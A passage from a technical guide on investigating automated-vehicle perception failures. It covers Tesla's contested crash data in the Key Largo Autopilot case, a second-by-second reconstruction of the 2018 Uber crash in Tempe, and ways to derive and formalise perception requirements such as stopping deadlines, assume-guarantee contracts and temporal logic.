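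The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data on purpose and asked the federal judge in the case, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against the company without a trial. She refused in an April 2025 order because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data or had tried to destroy it. She called the failure to find the snapshot negligent and ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data, including their lawyers' and experts' fees.

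Tesla's explanation is close to that finding. Its lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, and he told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide data that helped its case. Some later coverage is harsher than the record supports. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge found "willful" violations in October 2025, but that ruling came in a different lawsuit, as Electrek had previously reported. Suspicions of deletion can be wrong. Lawyers in a Texas case against Tesla alleged that it had probably deleted Autopilot data, then learned during discovery that it had not, according to a correction in Kushner's article.

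There may be no server copy of the data from older crashes. A Tesla engineer testified at the trial that the company did not keep crash records for its driver-assistance system until March 2018 (Burnett, *Tesla did not keep early Autopilot crash data, engineer admits*).

### Getting the data decoded

An investigator with a perfect copy of the data may still be unable to read it. Tesla stored its crash data in a proprietary format that only the company could decode, as Kushner notes, and the plaintiffs complained that some of what it handed over was unsearchable. An investigator needs either the version of the manufacturer's decoding software that matches the car's or a description of every field. Without these, a distance of 52 in an object list could be in metres or feet, and measured from the camera or the front bumper. In March 2024, a magistrate judge in the Benavides case told Tesla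 to supply a glossary with its log data.

In the end the Key Largo plaintiffs did without Tesla's decoder. In a few days, greentheonly built an augmented video from the snapshot, and both sides relied on it at trial. Outsiders who decode the data may misread a field and mistake the result for a perception error. An investigator can check the decoding by comparing the decoded speed with the event data recorder's, or by drawing the decoded objects over the camera images to see whether they line up.

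### What the recovered data showed

The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. It also shows the system planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds that the car also detected the stop sign, the stop line and the edge of the road, which neither side disputed. The car gave no collision warning and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and recorded no reason.

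At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second. If the speed stayed constant, the events fall in this order:

| Event | Distance ahead | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | Over 3.8 seconds |
| Video shows a detected vehicle | About 170 feet | About 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot shuts off | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| Video shows a detected pedestrian | About 116 feet | About 1.3 seconds |

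Smith argued that the video showed how much time McGee would have had to react if he had been watching the road. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments could be right, since a driver and a car can both fail to respond to the same truck. The jury gave McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%.

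The video suggests that perception detected the truck. Perception reported a vehicle and a pedestrian, but a later part of the system still planned a path through the vehicle. Tesla said the car did not brake because its emergency braking was designed to respond only to objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden the car by pressing the accelerator. The parties agreed that this had lifted the cruise control's 45 mph limit, and that about 66 seconds before impact the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled emergency braking.

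Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. Another, the autonomous vehicle specialist Mary Cummings, testified that she did not know why the car had ignored the danger, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*. The snapshot recorded what the car detected and planned, but investigators also need the braking software's rules to work out why the car didn't brake.

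The video does not fully rule out a perception failure either, because the software may have detected the Tahoe too late. Suppose the car started braking half a second after detection and slowed by 26 feet per second each second, which is hard braking on a dry road. It would need about 203 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the software first detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, the car would still have hit it at about 28 mph. If it detected the Tahoe at 350 feet, the car could have stopped with nearly 150 feet to spare. The plaintiffs' radar claim therefore matters, but a radar return does not show that the software recognised a vehicle. Signs and barriers also produce returns, and driver-assistance software has often discounted returns from stationary objects to avoid braking for them.

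### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that the dispute over the data had turned the jury against the company and was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. Three witnesses had testified only about that dispute. The judge had ruled that the data handling could not support punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew it was at fault.

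In February 2026 the judge rejected the motion, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The appeal was still pending at that point (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

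### Who controls access

Police can seize the computers, as Riso did, but this doesn't give them the means to read the data. He closed his case without the snapshot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates selected transport accidents, has more technical expertise and can bring the manufacturer's engineers into an investigation. However, it investigates only a few road crashes, and in Key Largo it only told Riso what data the car would have produced. Its conclusions are also of limited use in a lawsuit. Judge Bloom excluded the NTSB's opinions and findings of probable cause about an earlier Tesla crash from the trial.

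A court can order a manufacturer to search its servers and hand over files, but the court depends on the manufacturer's account of what the search found. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs could challenge that account only because they had the copy of the data stored in the car. The manufacturer also controls what reaches the public, as with the redacted report on Cruise's 2023 collision.

That kind of check may be harder with newer cars. Tesla has been tightening access to its crash data, and greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. That is one person's judgement, and he and Lewis have since begun work on a fatal crash in Illinois involving a 2025 Tesla. Encryption is the main technical obstacle to recovering data from modern computers generally. If the car encrypts its storage, a bit-by-bit copy contains only scrambled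 data, and the key may be inside the processor on the original circuit board. An investigator should preserve the whole computer as well as the copy, because a court order to decrypt the data may be useless if the board is gone.

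## Building the timeline of inputs and outputs

Once the data is readable, an investigator has several records of the same few seconds, such as object lists, sensor frames, speeds from the event data recorder and perhaps a video of the driver. The investigator has to place these on one timeline to determine what the perception module received at a given moment and what it returned. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) says the central challenge of reconstructing the moments before a crash is aligning such evidence when some of it is missing or contradictory.

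One detailed public example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified Herzberg in the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds more precise speeds and some distances.

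### Putting the records on one clock

A timestamp is only an estimate of when a sensor captured its data. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes the true capture time from the time the sensor's local clock attaches to the message, and the difference is the sensor's clock offset. *CATS-V2V* (2025) notes that a timing error of even 20 milliseconds misplaces an object by 40 cm at a relative speed of 72 km/h.

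If two recorders don't share a clock, the investigator can align them using an event that both captured. Hard braking, for example, appears in both the event data recorder's speeds and the driving system's log, so the investigator can shift one speed curve in time until it matches the other. One match gives the offset between the clocks, but measuring their drift takes a second. Suppose the two logs differ by 2.40 seconds at a traffic light ten minutes before the crash and by 2.43 seconds at the last braking. One clock has gained 0.03 seconds on the other in ten minutes. At that rate, the drift over the final six seconds is negligible, so the investigator can subtract 2.43 seconds from one log's timestamps throughout that period.

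In Tempe, Volvo's control modules recorded 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and Uber's log contained most of the same data. The NTSB compared the two and found that they matched on the car's motion.

Investigators usually set the impact as time zero and give earlier events negative times. This requires a clear sign of first contact, which a collision with a pedestrian may not produce. In the Tempe crash, the airbags did not deploy, and the driver's seat belt tightened 1.7 seconds after the impact, when the car struck Herzberg a second time. An investigator who mistook the belt's tightening for the impact would have placed the first detection at −7.3 seconds instead of −5.6. Video is a better guide, but a camera running at 20 frames a second records an image only every 0.05 seconds, and a car at 39 mph travels almost three feet in that time.

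Some questions need much less precision. Phone records accurate to the minute were enough to show that the operator's account had streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59, which covered the whole drive. The NTSB needed video from a camera facing her to establish when she last looked away from the road. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it.

### Matching outputs to frames

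If each object list includes the number or capture time of its source frame, the investigator can easily match the list to the frame. Otherwise, the investigator has to subtract the module's processing time from the list's publication time and choose the frame captured closest to the result.

*V2U4Real* (2026), a dataset recorded from a car and a drone, pairs the two vehicles' laser scans by nearest-frame matching, with a mismatch of at most 20 milliseconds. A close match is enough for training data, but a crash investigator needs the frame that the module actually used. Suppose a laser scanner produces a frame every 100 milliseconds and processing takes 80 to 220 milliseconds. A list published at −2.00 seconds could then come from the frame at −2.10 or the one at −2.20. If a pedestrian first appears in the later frame but the module used the earlier one, matching the list to the later frame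 would make the module seem to have missed her when it had not yet processed a frame that showed her.

### Following one person and labelling the scene

A tracker gives each object a number and may assign a new one if it loses the object and finds it again. An investigator who searches the log only for track 17 will miss the same pedestrian's later records under track 23, but can find them by following her position. A person walking at 1.7 metres per second moves 17 cm in a tenth of a second. If track 23 starts about that far from where track 17 ended, and nobody else is within several metres, the two are almost certainly the same person. If two people's paths cross, the investigator has to check the images.

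The investigator should join the tracks on the timeline but keep their original numbers, because the planner and predictor may have treated track 23 as someone who had just appeared. Similarly, in Tempe, a change of class alone made the software treat Herzberg as a new object.

People then have to label what was really there by marking the class and position of every relevant object in each frame. Ideally, they do this without seeing the module's output, which could influence them. Two people should label the same frames independently so that their disagreements show where the truth is uncertain. They can use later frames to identify an object that was a smudge in an earlier one, but this doesn't show that the module could have recognised it at the time.

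Labellers also need rules for ambiguous cases before they start, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a bicycle or both. The NTSB counted Herzberg as a pedestrian, so by that classification the software's "bicycle" label was an error.

Video alone can mislead labellers. Herzberg is visible in the Tempe recordings for only about the last 2 seconds, starting with her shoes. Someone working from the video would have marked the road as empty for about three and a half seconds after the radar first detected her. The street was also less dark than it looks in the recordings. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle along Herzberg's likely path. Another officer, driving the same car at 5 mph, reported seeing the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet before the impact site. The driver was moving slowly and knew what to look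 for, so this doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg. But NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour also found visibility considerably better than in the video.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted where the object would go. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

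| Time (seconds) | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, by radar | None |
| −5.2 | 45 | Other, by lidar (the laser scanner) | Static |
| −4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, by lidar | Static |
| −3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, by lidar | Along the left lane |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other, by lidar | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
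| −2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, by lidar | Static |
| −2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, by lidar | Along the left lane |
| −1.5 | 44 | Unknown, by lidar | Static, partly in the car's path |
| −1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, by lidar | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| −0.2 | 40 | Bicycle, by lidar | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0 (impact) | 39 | | |

At −1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By −1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. At −0.2 seconds the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel at −0.02 seconds and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

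A simple check on any timeline is to multiply speeds by times and compare the results with distances from another part of the record. Here, the speeds give about 360 feet from the first detection to the impact, and about 249 feet from −3.9 seconds to the impact. The NTSB's distances are 350 and 243 feet, so the two sets agree to within 3%. A half-second error in the times would have produced a discrepancy of over 30 feet.

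The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph as it approached Herzberg because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The software had planned this slowdown at −3.6 seconds. In the speed column alone, it looks like a response to her. An investigator can learn the actual reason only from the planner's log, which records it along with the speed.

### Why the software did not expect her to cross

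The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and a goal that depended on its class. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as static, ignoring it as an obstacle unless it was already in the car's path.

When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history. At −5.2 seconds it classified Herzberg as an unknown object with no history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. A second later it reclassified her as a vehicle, again with no history. Once that class had lasted for 0.3 seconds, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Then the class began to alternate, and after each change the software again stopped using her history. The software had detected a moving person, but before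 −1.2 seconds it never predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

The discarded positions were enough to predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path. At −5.6 seconds she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At −3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which, judging by the lane widths, began about 20 feet from that kerb. She had walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 6 feet per second. The car's lane began 13.6 feet further on, so at the same pace she would reach it in about 2.3 seconds, at −1.6 seconds. The software first placed her partly in the car's path at −1.5 seconds. These positions are approximate, but extending a straight line through two of them would have predicted the crossing more than two seconds before the software registered it.

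Losing the history explains only part of the wrong prediction. The class stayed at "bicycle" from −2.5 to −1.5 seconds, so the software could build up a second of history, during which Herzberg moved nearly 6 feet sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the class seems to have outweighed the movement that the sensors measured.

Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would have avoided this. The software set no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their paths from their measured speed and direction as long as it continuously classified them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

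### What a log of detections would have hidden

If the car had recorded only that it detected an object and where, the log would show Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Perception would appear to have worked, and an investigator would probably suspect that the planner had failed to respond to an obstacle.

Adding the classes would show that perception misclassified her, but not why this mattered, because a car should avoid hitting vehicles and bicycles too. Only the predicted paths connect the wrong class with the failure to slow down. For example, they show that when the class changed from "vehicle" to "other", the prediction went back to "static", which the class change alone would not reveal.

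The first public timeline, in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, was much less detailed. Published two months after the crash, the report put the first observations at about 6 seconds before impact. In this account, the software classified Herzberg first as "unknown", then as "vehicle" and then as "bicycle", and its forecast of her path varied. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but Uber did not enable such braking while the computer was driving. The report did not mention the discarded history. On the day the report came out, Fortune (2018) opened its story by reporting that the system had detected Herzberg but automatic braking was disabled. That was a fair reading of the evidence then available, and it focused attention on the brakes.

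The later timeline corrected the first detection to 5.6 seconds and the first class to "vehicle". The preliminary report had described the system as not designed to alert the operator, but the later reports record an audible alert at −0.2 seconds. An investigator should therefore keep each version of a timeline and the data behind it, so that others can see which conclusions depended on entries that later changed.

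### What the Tempe record leaves open

Investigators built the timeline from Uber's data summary and a playback of the sensor data that Uber provided at the NTSB's request. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division was a member of the group that worked on the timeline. This kind of company involvement is normal in NTSB investigations, and nothing in the reports suggests that Uber altered the data. But the comparison with Volvo's modules could confirm only the car's motion, because no independent recorder had stored the classes or predicted paths.

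The table also lists only changes in class and predicted path, with each value lasting until the next entry. Between −3.8 and −2.7 seconds, the class alternated "several times", but the table gives neither the number of changes nor their times, so readers can't tell whether "vehicle" usually lasted for half a second or for a single frame. The table also omits the classifier's scores and the sensor frame behind each output, so it can't show how close the software came to the right answer.

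The table also lacks camera results, attributing every classification to radar or lidar even though the system combined radar, lidar and camera data to classify objects. An engineer looking for the fault would want to know whether the camera software ever detected a person and, if so, whether the step that combined the sensor data overruled that detection.

It is also unclear why the software never chose "pedestrian". Both the *Vehicle Automation Report* and the final report attribute this to the lack of a crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing. But as they describe the software, crosswalks affected the goal assigned to a pedestrian, and people elsewhere could still be classed as pedestrians. The final report also gives a more general reason, that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The path rules are not entirely clear either. As described, they should have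 predicted that an object newly classed as a bicycle would travel along its lane, but at −2.6 seconds the software predicted that it would be static. A note to the table says that path prediction used more factors than the table lists.

Finally, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took over. By the final report's figures, the car lost 2.7 mph in the second before −0.2 seconds and another 1.5 mph in the next 0.18 seconds. The sharper drop is consistent with a slowdown that had already started, but there are too few readings to be sure.

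### Probable cause and a debugging verdict

In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works). The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

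The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

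In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green criticises how the NTSB ranked the causes. He argues that 72 routine runs of the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the NTSB recognised this but still named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The NTSB's own analysis gives his objection some support, since it describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

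A debugging verdict instead identifies which part of the software failed to do what the rest of the system relied on. The operator's attention doesn't affect that verdict. If she had looked up and braked in time, the log would have contained the same wrong classes up to that point, and Uber's engineers would have had the same fault to find.

The NTSB came closest to addressing this question when it found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. But that finding is about Uber's management. The NTSB expected a system in development to make such errors and asked how Uber had protected against them. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame. Its recommendations are meant to prevent future crashes, and a second operator or an active emergency brake can help do that whichever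 module is wrong.

To decide where the bug was, an investigator would have to separate two errors that the NTSB's finding combines. The perception module misclassified Herzberg and kept changing her class, though its measurements of her position seem to have been accurate. The prediction software then discarded those measurements whenever the class changed. Whether this failure counts as a perception fault depends on how stable the class had to be for the prediction software to work, and on whether anyone at Uber had required perception to keep it that stable.

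## Working out what the rest of the system expected

The changing object classification in the Tempe log counts as a perception fault only if it broke an interface expectation. The same output can meet one expectation and break another. For example, if perception places a parked car 60 centimetres from its true position, a parking function may scrape the car, but a planner that stays 2 metres from everything will pass it safely.

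In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) say that a car maker and its supplier have to settle, for example, whether the classifier must correctly classify every object within range of the laser scanner or only objects above a certain size in the image. They point out that without such a requirement, any behaviour is acceptable and nobody can test for a failure.

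### Why test accuracy does not settle a single frame

Developers usually know how often a detector is right on a test set. Kästner and colleagues describe such figures as measures of how well a model fits its task, and note that people may not even agree on the correct answer for a single example. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in its test set. After a crash, that figure is compatible with both the supplier's argument that the missed person was one of the other 5% and the operator's reply that the detector should never miss anyone 20 metres ahead of the car.

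An average also gives every miss the same weight. A car travelling at speed v must decelerate at v² ÷ 2d to stop within distance d. At 15 metres per second, with a person standing 100 metres ahead, a one-second miss raises the required deceleration from 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second squared (m/s²). With the person 30 metres ahead, the same miss raises it from 3.75 to 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

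*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a measure for missed objects that reflects the hardest braking the miss would have made necessary. For a false object, it multiplies the duration of the error by the average braking the error would have caused. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also considers an object's relevance and the time taken to detect it, but combines everything into one score. A single score helps a developer compare two detectors, but an investigator needs the separate parts.

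### Where to look for the expectation

Documents written before the crash carry the most authority. The interface document describes what each field of the object list means and how often the list arrives. The safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, should connect those fields to hazards on the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the typical form of a perception requirement, which is that perception must detect an object at a certain distance with a specified accuracy. An investigator needs the version of each document in force on the day of the crash and should check how its requirements are defined. "Within 60 metres" could mean from the sensor or from the bumper, and the requirement may or may not cover a person half hidden by a parked van.

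*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) observes that a component's requirements rarely state what neighbouring components assume about it, so the next source is the code that reads the component's output. Its thresholds, timeouts and default values reflect expectations about that output. Uber's software ignored an object classed as "other" unless it was already in the car's path, so the planner relied on perception to give any moving hazard a more specific class. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a score threshold of 0.75 and warns that a sudden drop in an object's score could make a car release its brakes too early. A planner that uses this threshold relies on the score staying above 0.75 throughout the stop, even if no document mentions it.

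The code shows what the software relied on, which may differ from what the teams agreed. Suppose the interface document allows an object list to arrive up to 300 milliseconds late, but the planner treats any list older than 200 milliseconds as empty. If a list arrives 250 milliseconds late and the car hits someone, the perception module's output was within the agreed limit, and the planner violated the agreement by treating the list as empty.

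The third source of evidence is the planner's tests, which can show the conditions in which the planner worked but not whether anyone required perception to provide them. Engineers often test a planner in simulation with exact object positions. They design controllers in a similar way, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that controller designers commonly assume the perception estimate will at least become correct over time. If every test used perfect object lists, the planner's good results depended on them. If the tests added position errors of up to 30 centimetres but never removed an object for a few frames, nobody knew how the planner would handle a flickering detection.

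Testimony from engineers ranks lower because they give it after the crash and their employer may be liable, but it is often the only evidence of why a rule exists. For example, Uber itself gave the NTSB the reason for its one-second braking delay. An investigator should show engineers the log only after asking them what they expected.

The last source is a calculation from the vehicle's safety goal, such as not hitting a person in the road. It has the least authority because the investigator makes it with the crash in mind. But it is available when every other source is missing, and it can show that a documented requirement was too weak to keep the car safe.

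### Calculating the deadline in Tempe

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the figures for such a calculation. Uber limited the planner to 7 m/s² of braking and to a jerk, the rate at which braking changes, of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a full stop has two stages:

- Building up to full braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The car covers 19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.3 metres and slows to 14.8 metres per second.
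- Stopping from there at 7 m/s² takes another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 15.6 metres.

The total is about 41 metres, which a car at a constant 19.7 metres per second covers in 2.1 seconds. For a full stop, the planner therefore needed output at least about 2.1 seconds before impact showing that Herzberg would be in the car's path. That output came at −1.2 seconds, 0.9 seconds too late. The output showing a partial overlap, at −1.5 seconds, was also too late.

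The deadline depends heavily on the jerk limit, which Uber raised to 20 m/s³ after the crash:

| Jerk limit, with braking of up to 7 m/s² | Stopping distance from 44 mph | Latest useful output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s³, as on the night | 41 m | −2.1 s |
| 20 m/s³, as after the crash | 31 m | −1.6 s |
| None | 28 m | −1.4 s |

The same perception output could thus be late for one planner and on time for another. An output at −1.2 seconds was too late for all three planners, because the car would have had to brake immediately at more than 8 m/s² to stop in time.

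The calculation assumes a constant speed, a road with enough grip, no safety margin and no delay between the output and the brakes. A delay of 0.2 seconds would move the deadline to −2.3 seconds. The car was also travelling at 45 mph until shortly before −1.5 seconds and then slowed for its turn, and accounting for both moves the deadline about a tenth of a second earlier. But the deadline could also be later, because −2.1 seconds is the deadline for a full stop and a partial slowdown might have been enough to miss Herzberg. She was walking at nearly 6 feet per second, so if the car had arrived one second later, she would have been about 6 feet further on.

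Missing the deadline was especially serious because of how Uber handled emergencies. Whenever avoiding a collision needed more than the permitted braking or jerk, the software began the one-second delay, which gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked up to its limits only when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Unless the hazard moves away or proves false, a car that cannot stop in time at the start of that second is even less able to stop at the end of it. An output that missed the deadline by a tenth of a second could therefore deprive the car of nearly all its braking.

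If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, it would have hit Herzberg at an estimated 35 mph instead of 39. With the later jerk limit, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Perception and prediction account for the late warning, but Uber's emergency rules prevented the braking that was still possible.

### From a deadline to a requirement on perception

At −2.1 seconds Herzberg had not yet entered the car's lane, so the system would have needed a forecast to place her in the car's path. The prediction module makes forecasts, and perception had to give it a usable track early enough to do so. The investigator adds up the time each step needs to find out how early the track had to arrive.

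Suppose the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the planner decides to stop. In the Tempe log, prediction once took 0.3 seconds to start using an object's history after the object's class changed. If we allow perception 0.5 seconds to report a new object, the steps before braking take one second, during which the car travels 19.7 metres. Adding the 41 metres needed to stop gives a range of about 61 metres.

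The expectation can then read: whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is in view within 61 metres, the object list must contain, within 0.5 seconds, a track that is less than half a metre from the person's true position and keeps its number and class while the person remains in range. (The half-metre is an illustrative figure, and an investigator would derive it from the planner's safety margin.) In symbols, for a person p and a track k:

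□ ∀p [ dist(p) ≤ d → ◇≤t ∃k ( (|pos(k) − pos(p)| ≤ e ∧ steady(k)) W dist(p) > d ) ]

Here □ means "at all times", ◇≤t means "at some moment within t seconds", and W means "until, if ever". W is necessary because a log may end in a collision before the person leaves the range. A track is "steady" if it keeps its number and class.

At a constant 44 mph, the car came within 61 metres of Herzberg at about −3.1 seconds, so perception had to produce a steady track by −2.6 seconds. According to the log, the system classified her as a bicycle from −2.6 to −1.5 seconds. On class alone, perception just met the time limit. It broke the requirement when the class changed again at −1.5 seconds, but it was already too late for the car to stop fully, so that change can't explain why it failed to stop.

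If the rest of the system also needed the correct class, perception failed throughout, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The choice between "steady" and "steady and correct" largely determines whether the fault at −2.1 seconds lies with perception or with prediction, which expected a crossing "bicycle" to travel along the left lane. The time limit matters just as much, because a limit of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5 would have made the track late. An investigator should therefore settle the wording and numbers of the expectation before comparing it with the log.

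### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is one of several formal ways to write such expectations. It pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about its output, much as a routine has a precondition and a postcondition. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives one for a system inspired by Alice, Caltech's entry in a 2007 race for driverless cars. The assumption is that visibility isn't poor. The guarantee is that perception reports a car at each of three places in a junction if and only if a car is there. The contract is easy to check, but only after someone decides whether conditions such as a dark road count as poor visibility.

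Learned modules will occasionally break almost any strict guarantee. *ScenicProver* (2025) therefore attaches a probability to each contract, which is the chance that a run drawn from a given set of conditions satisfies it. This is more useful for approving a vehicle than for investigating one crash, because a module can meet a 99.9% guarantee and still fail on the run being investigated.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) derived a perception requirement from a vehicle-level hazard, a stopped car ahead. They assumed that every other component worked as designed. Their car travels at 40 km/h and starts braking gently about 35 metres from the stopped car. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash was 0.48 seconds, beginning 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

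The figures can be checked by hand. After gentle braking at 2.01 m/s², the car is doing about 7.9 m/s with 19.65 metres left. If it then accelerates at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left. Stopping from that speed takes 15.4 metres at its hardest braking, 2.86 m/s², so any longer interruption to the braking ends in a collision.

At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames. The tracker drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause this crash. Even 14 misses may do no harm if they are scattered, because the tracker never loses the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario and frame counts, 9 and 5, for a camera-based detector. These numbers hold only for a similar tracker, speed and brakes, so an investigator can reuse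 the method but needs to recalculate the numbers.

Salay and colleagues then tested a detector that uses laser scans. It missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. They raised these rates to 6.7% and 11% to allow for the small samples. At those rates, if misses were independent, the chance of at least 14 misses in the longest approach, which lasted 55 frames, would be about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. They concede that misses are not independent for an unusual-looking car, since a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it.

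At a miss rate of 5.2%, the probability of nine independent misses in a row is about 3 in a trillion. If the log from a crash contains such a run, the investigator can rule out bad luck and look for whatever made that object or scene hard to detect.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract sets out, for each true situation, the range of outputs that the rest of the system can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* defines it by two conditions. Conformance requires the module's actual output to fall within the range in every environment the contract covers. Correctness requires the controller to keep the car safe whichever output in the range it receives. Suppose the true gap to the car ahead is 30 metres and the contract allows any report from 27 to 33. A report of 36 breaks conformance. If a report of 32 would make the controller crash the car, the contract fails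 the correctness condition because its range is too wide.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated cruise control with two vision networks, using 45 scenarios in which perception errors had led to unsafe driving. For each output, their method worked out which true situations could have produced it and made the car respond to the most dangerous one. This kept the car safe in 33 scenarios (73%), and the corrected scenarios took an average of 2.8% longer to complete. They attribute the other 12 failures to real outputs that fell outside the ranges they had estimated from data.

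A moving car has to infer the true situation from its perception module's output. An investigator who has labelled the scene already knows the true situation, and can check directly whether the output was within the allowed range. The contract must still cover the conditions of the crash, and human experts choose which conditions to include. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used contracts to find states and conditions in which a simulated aircraft could land safely, and others, such as a low sun, that might make the landing unsafe.

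### Temporal logic for perception

Perception contracts of this kind apply to one output at a time. For expectations about a sequence of outputs, such as that an object's class must not change, researchers use temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a version for object lists and, with the Tempe crash in mind, formalised the requirement that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears.

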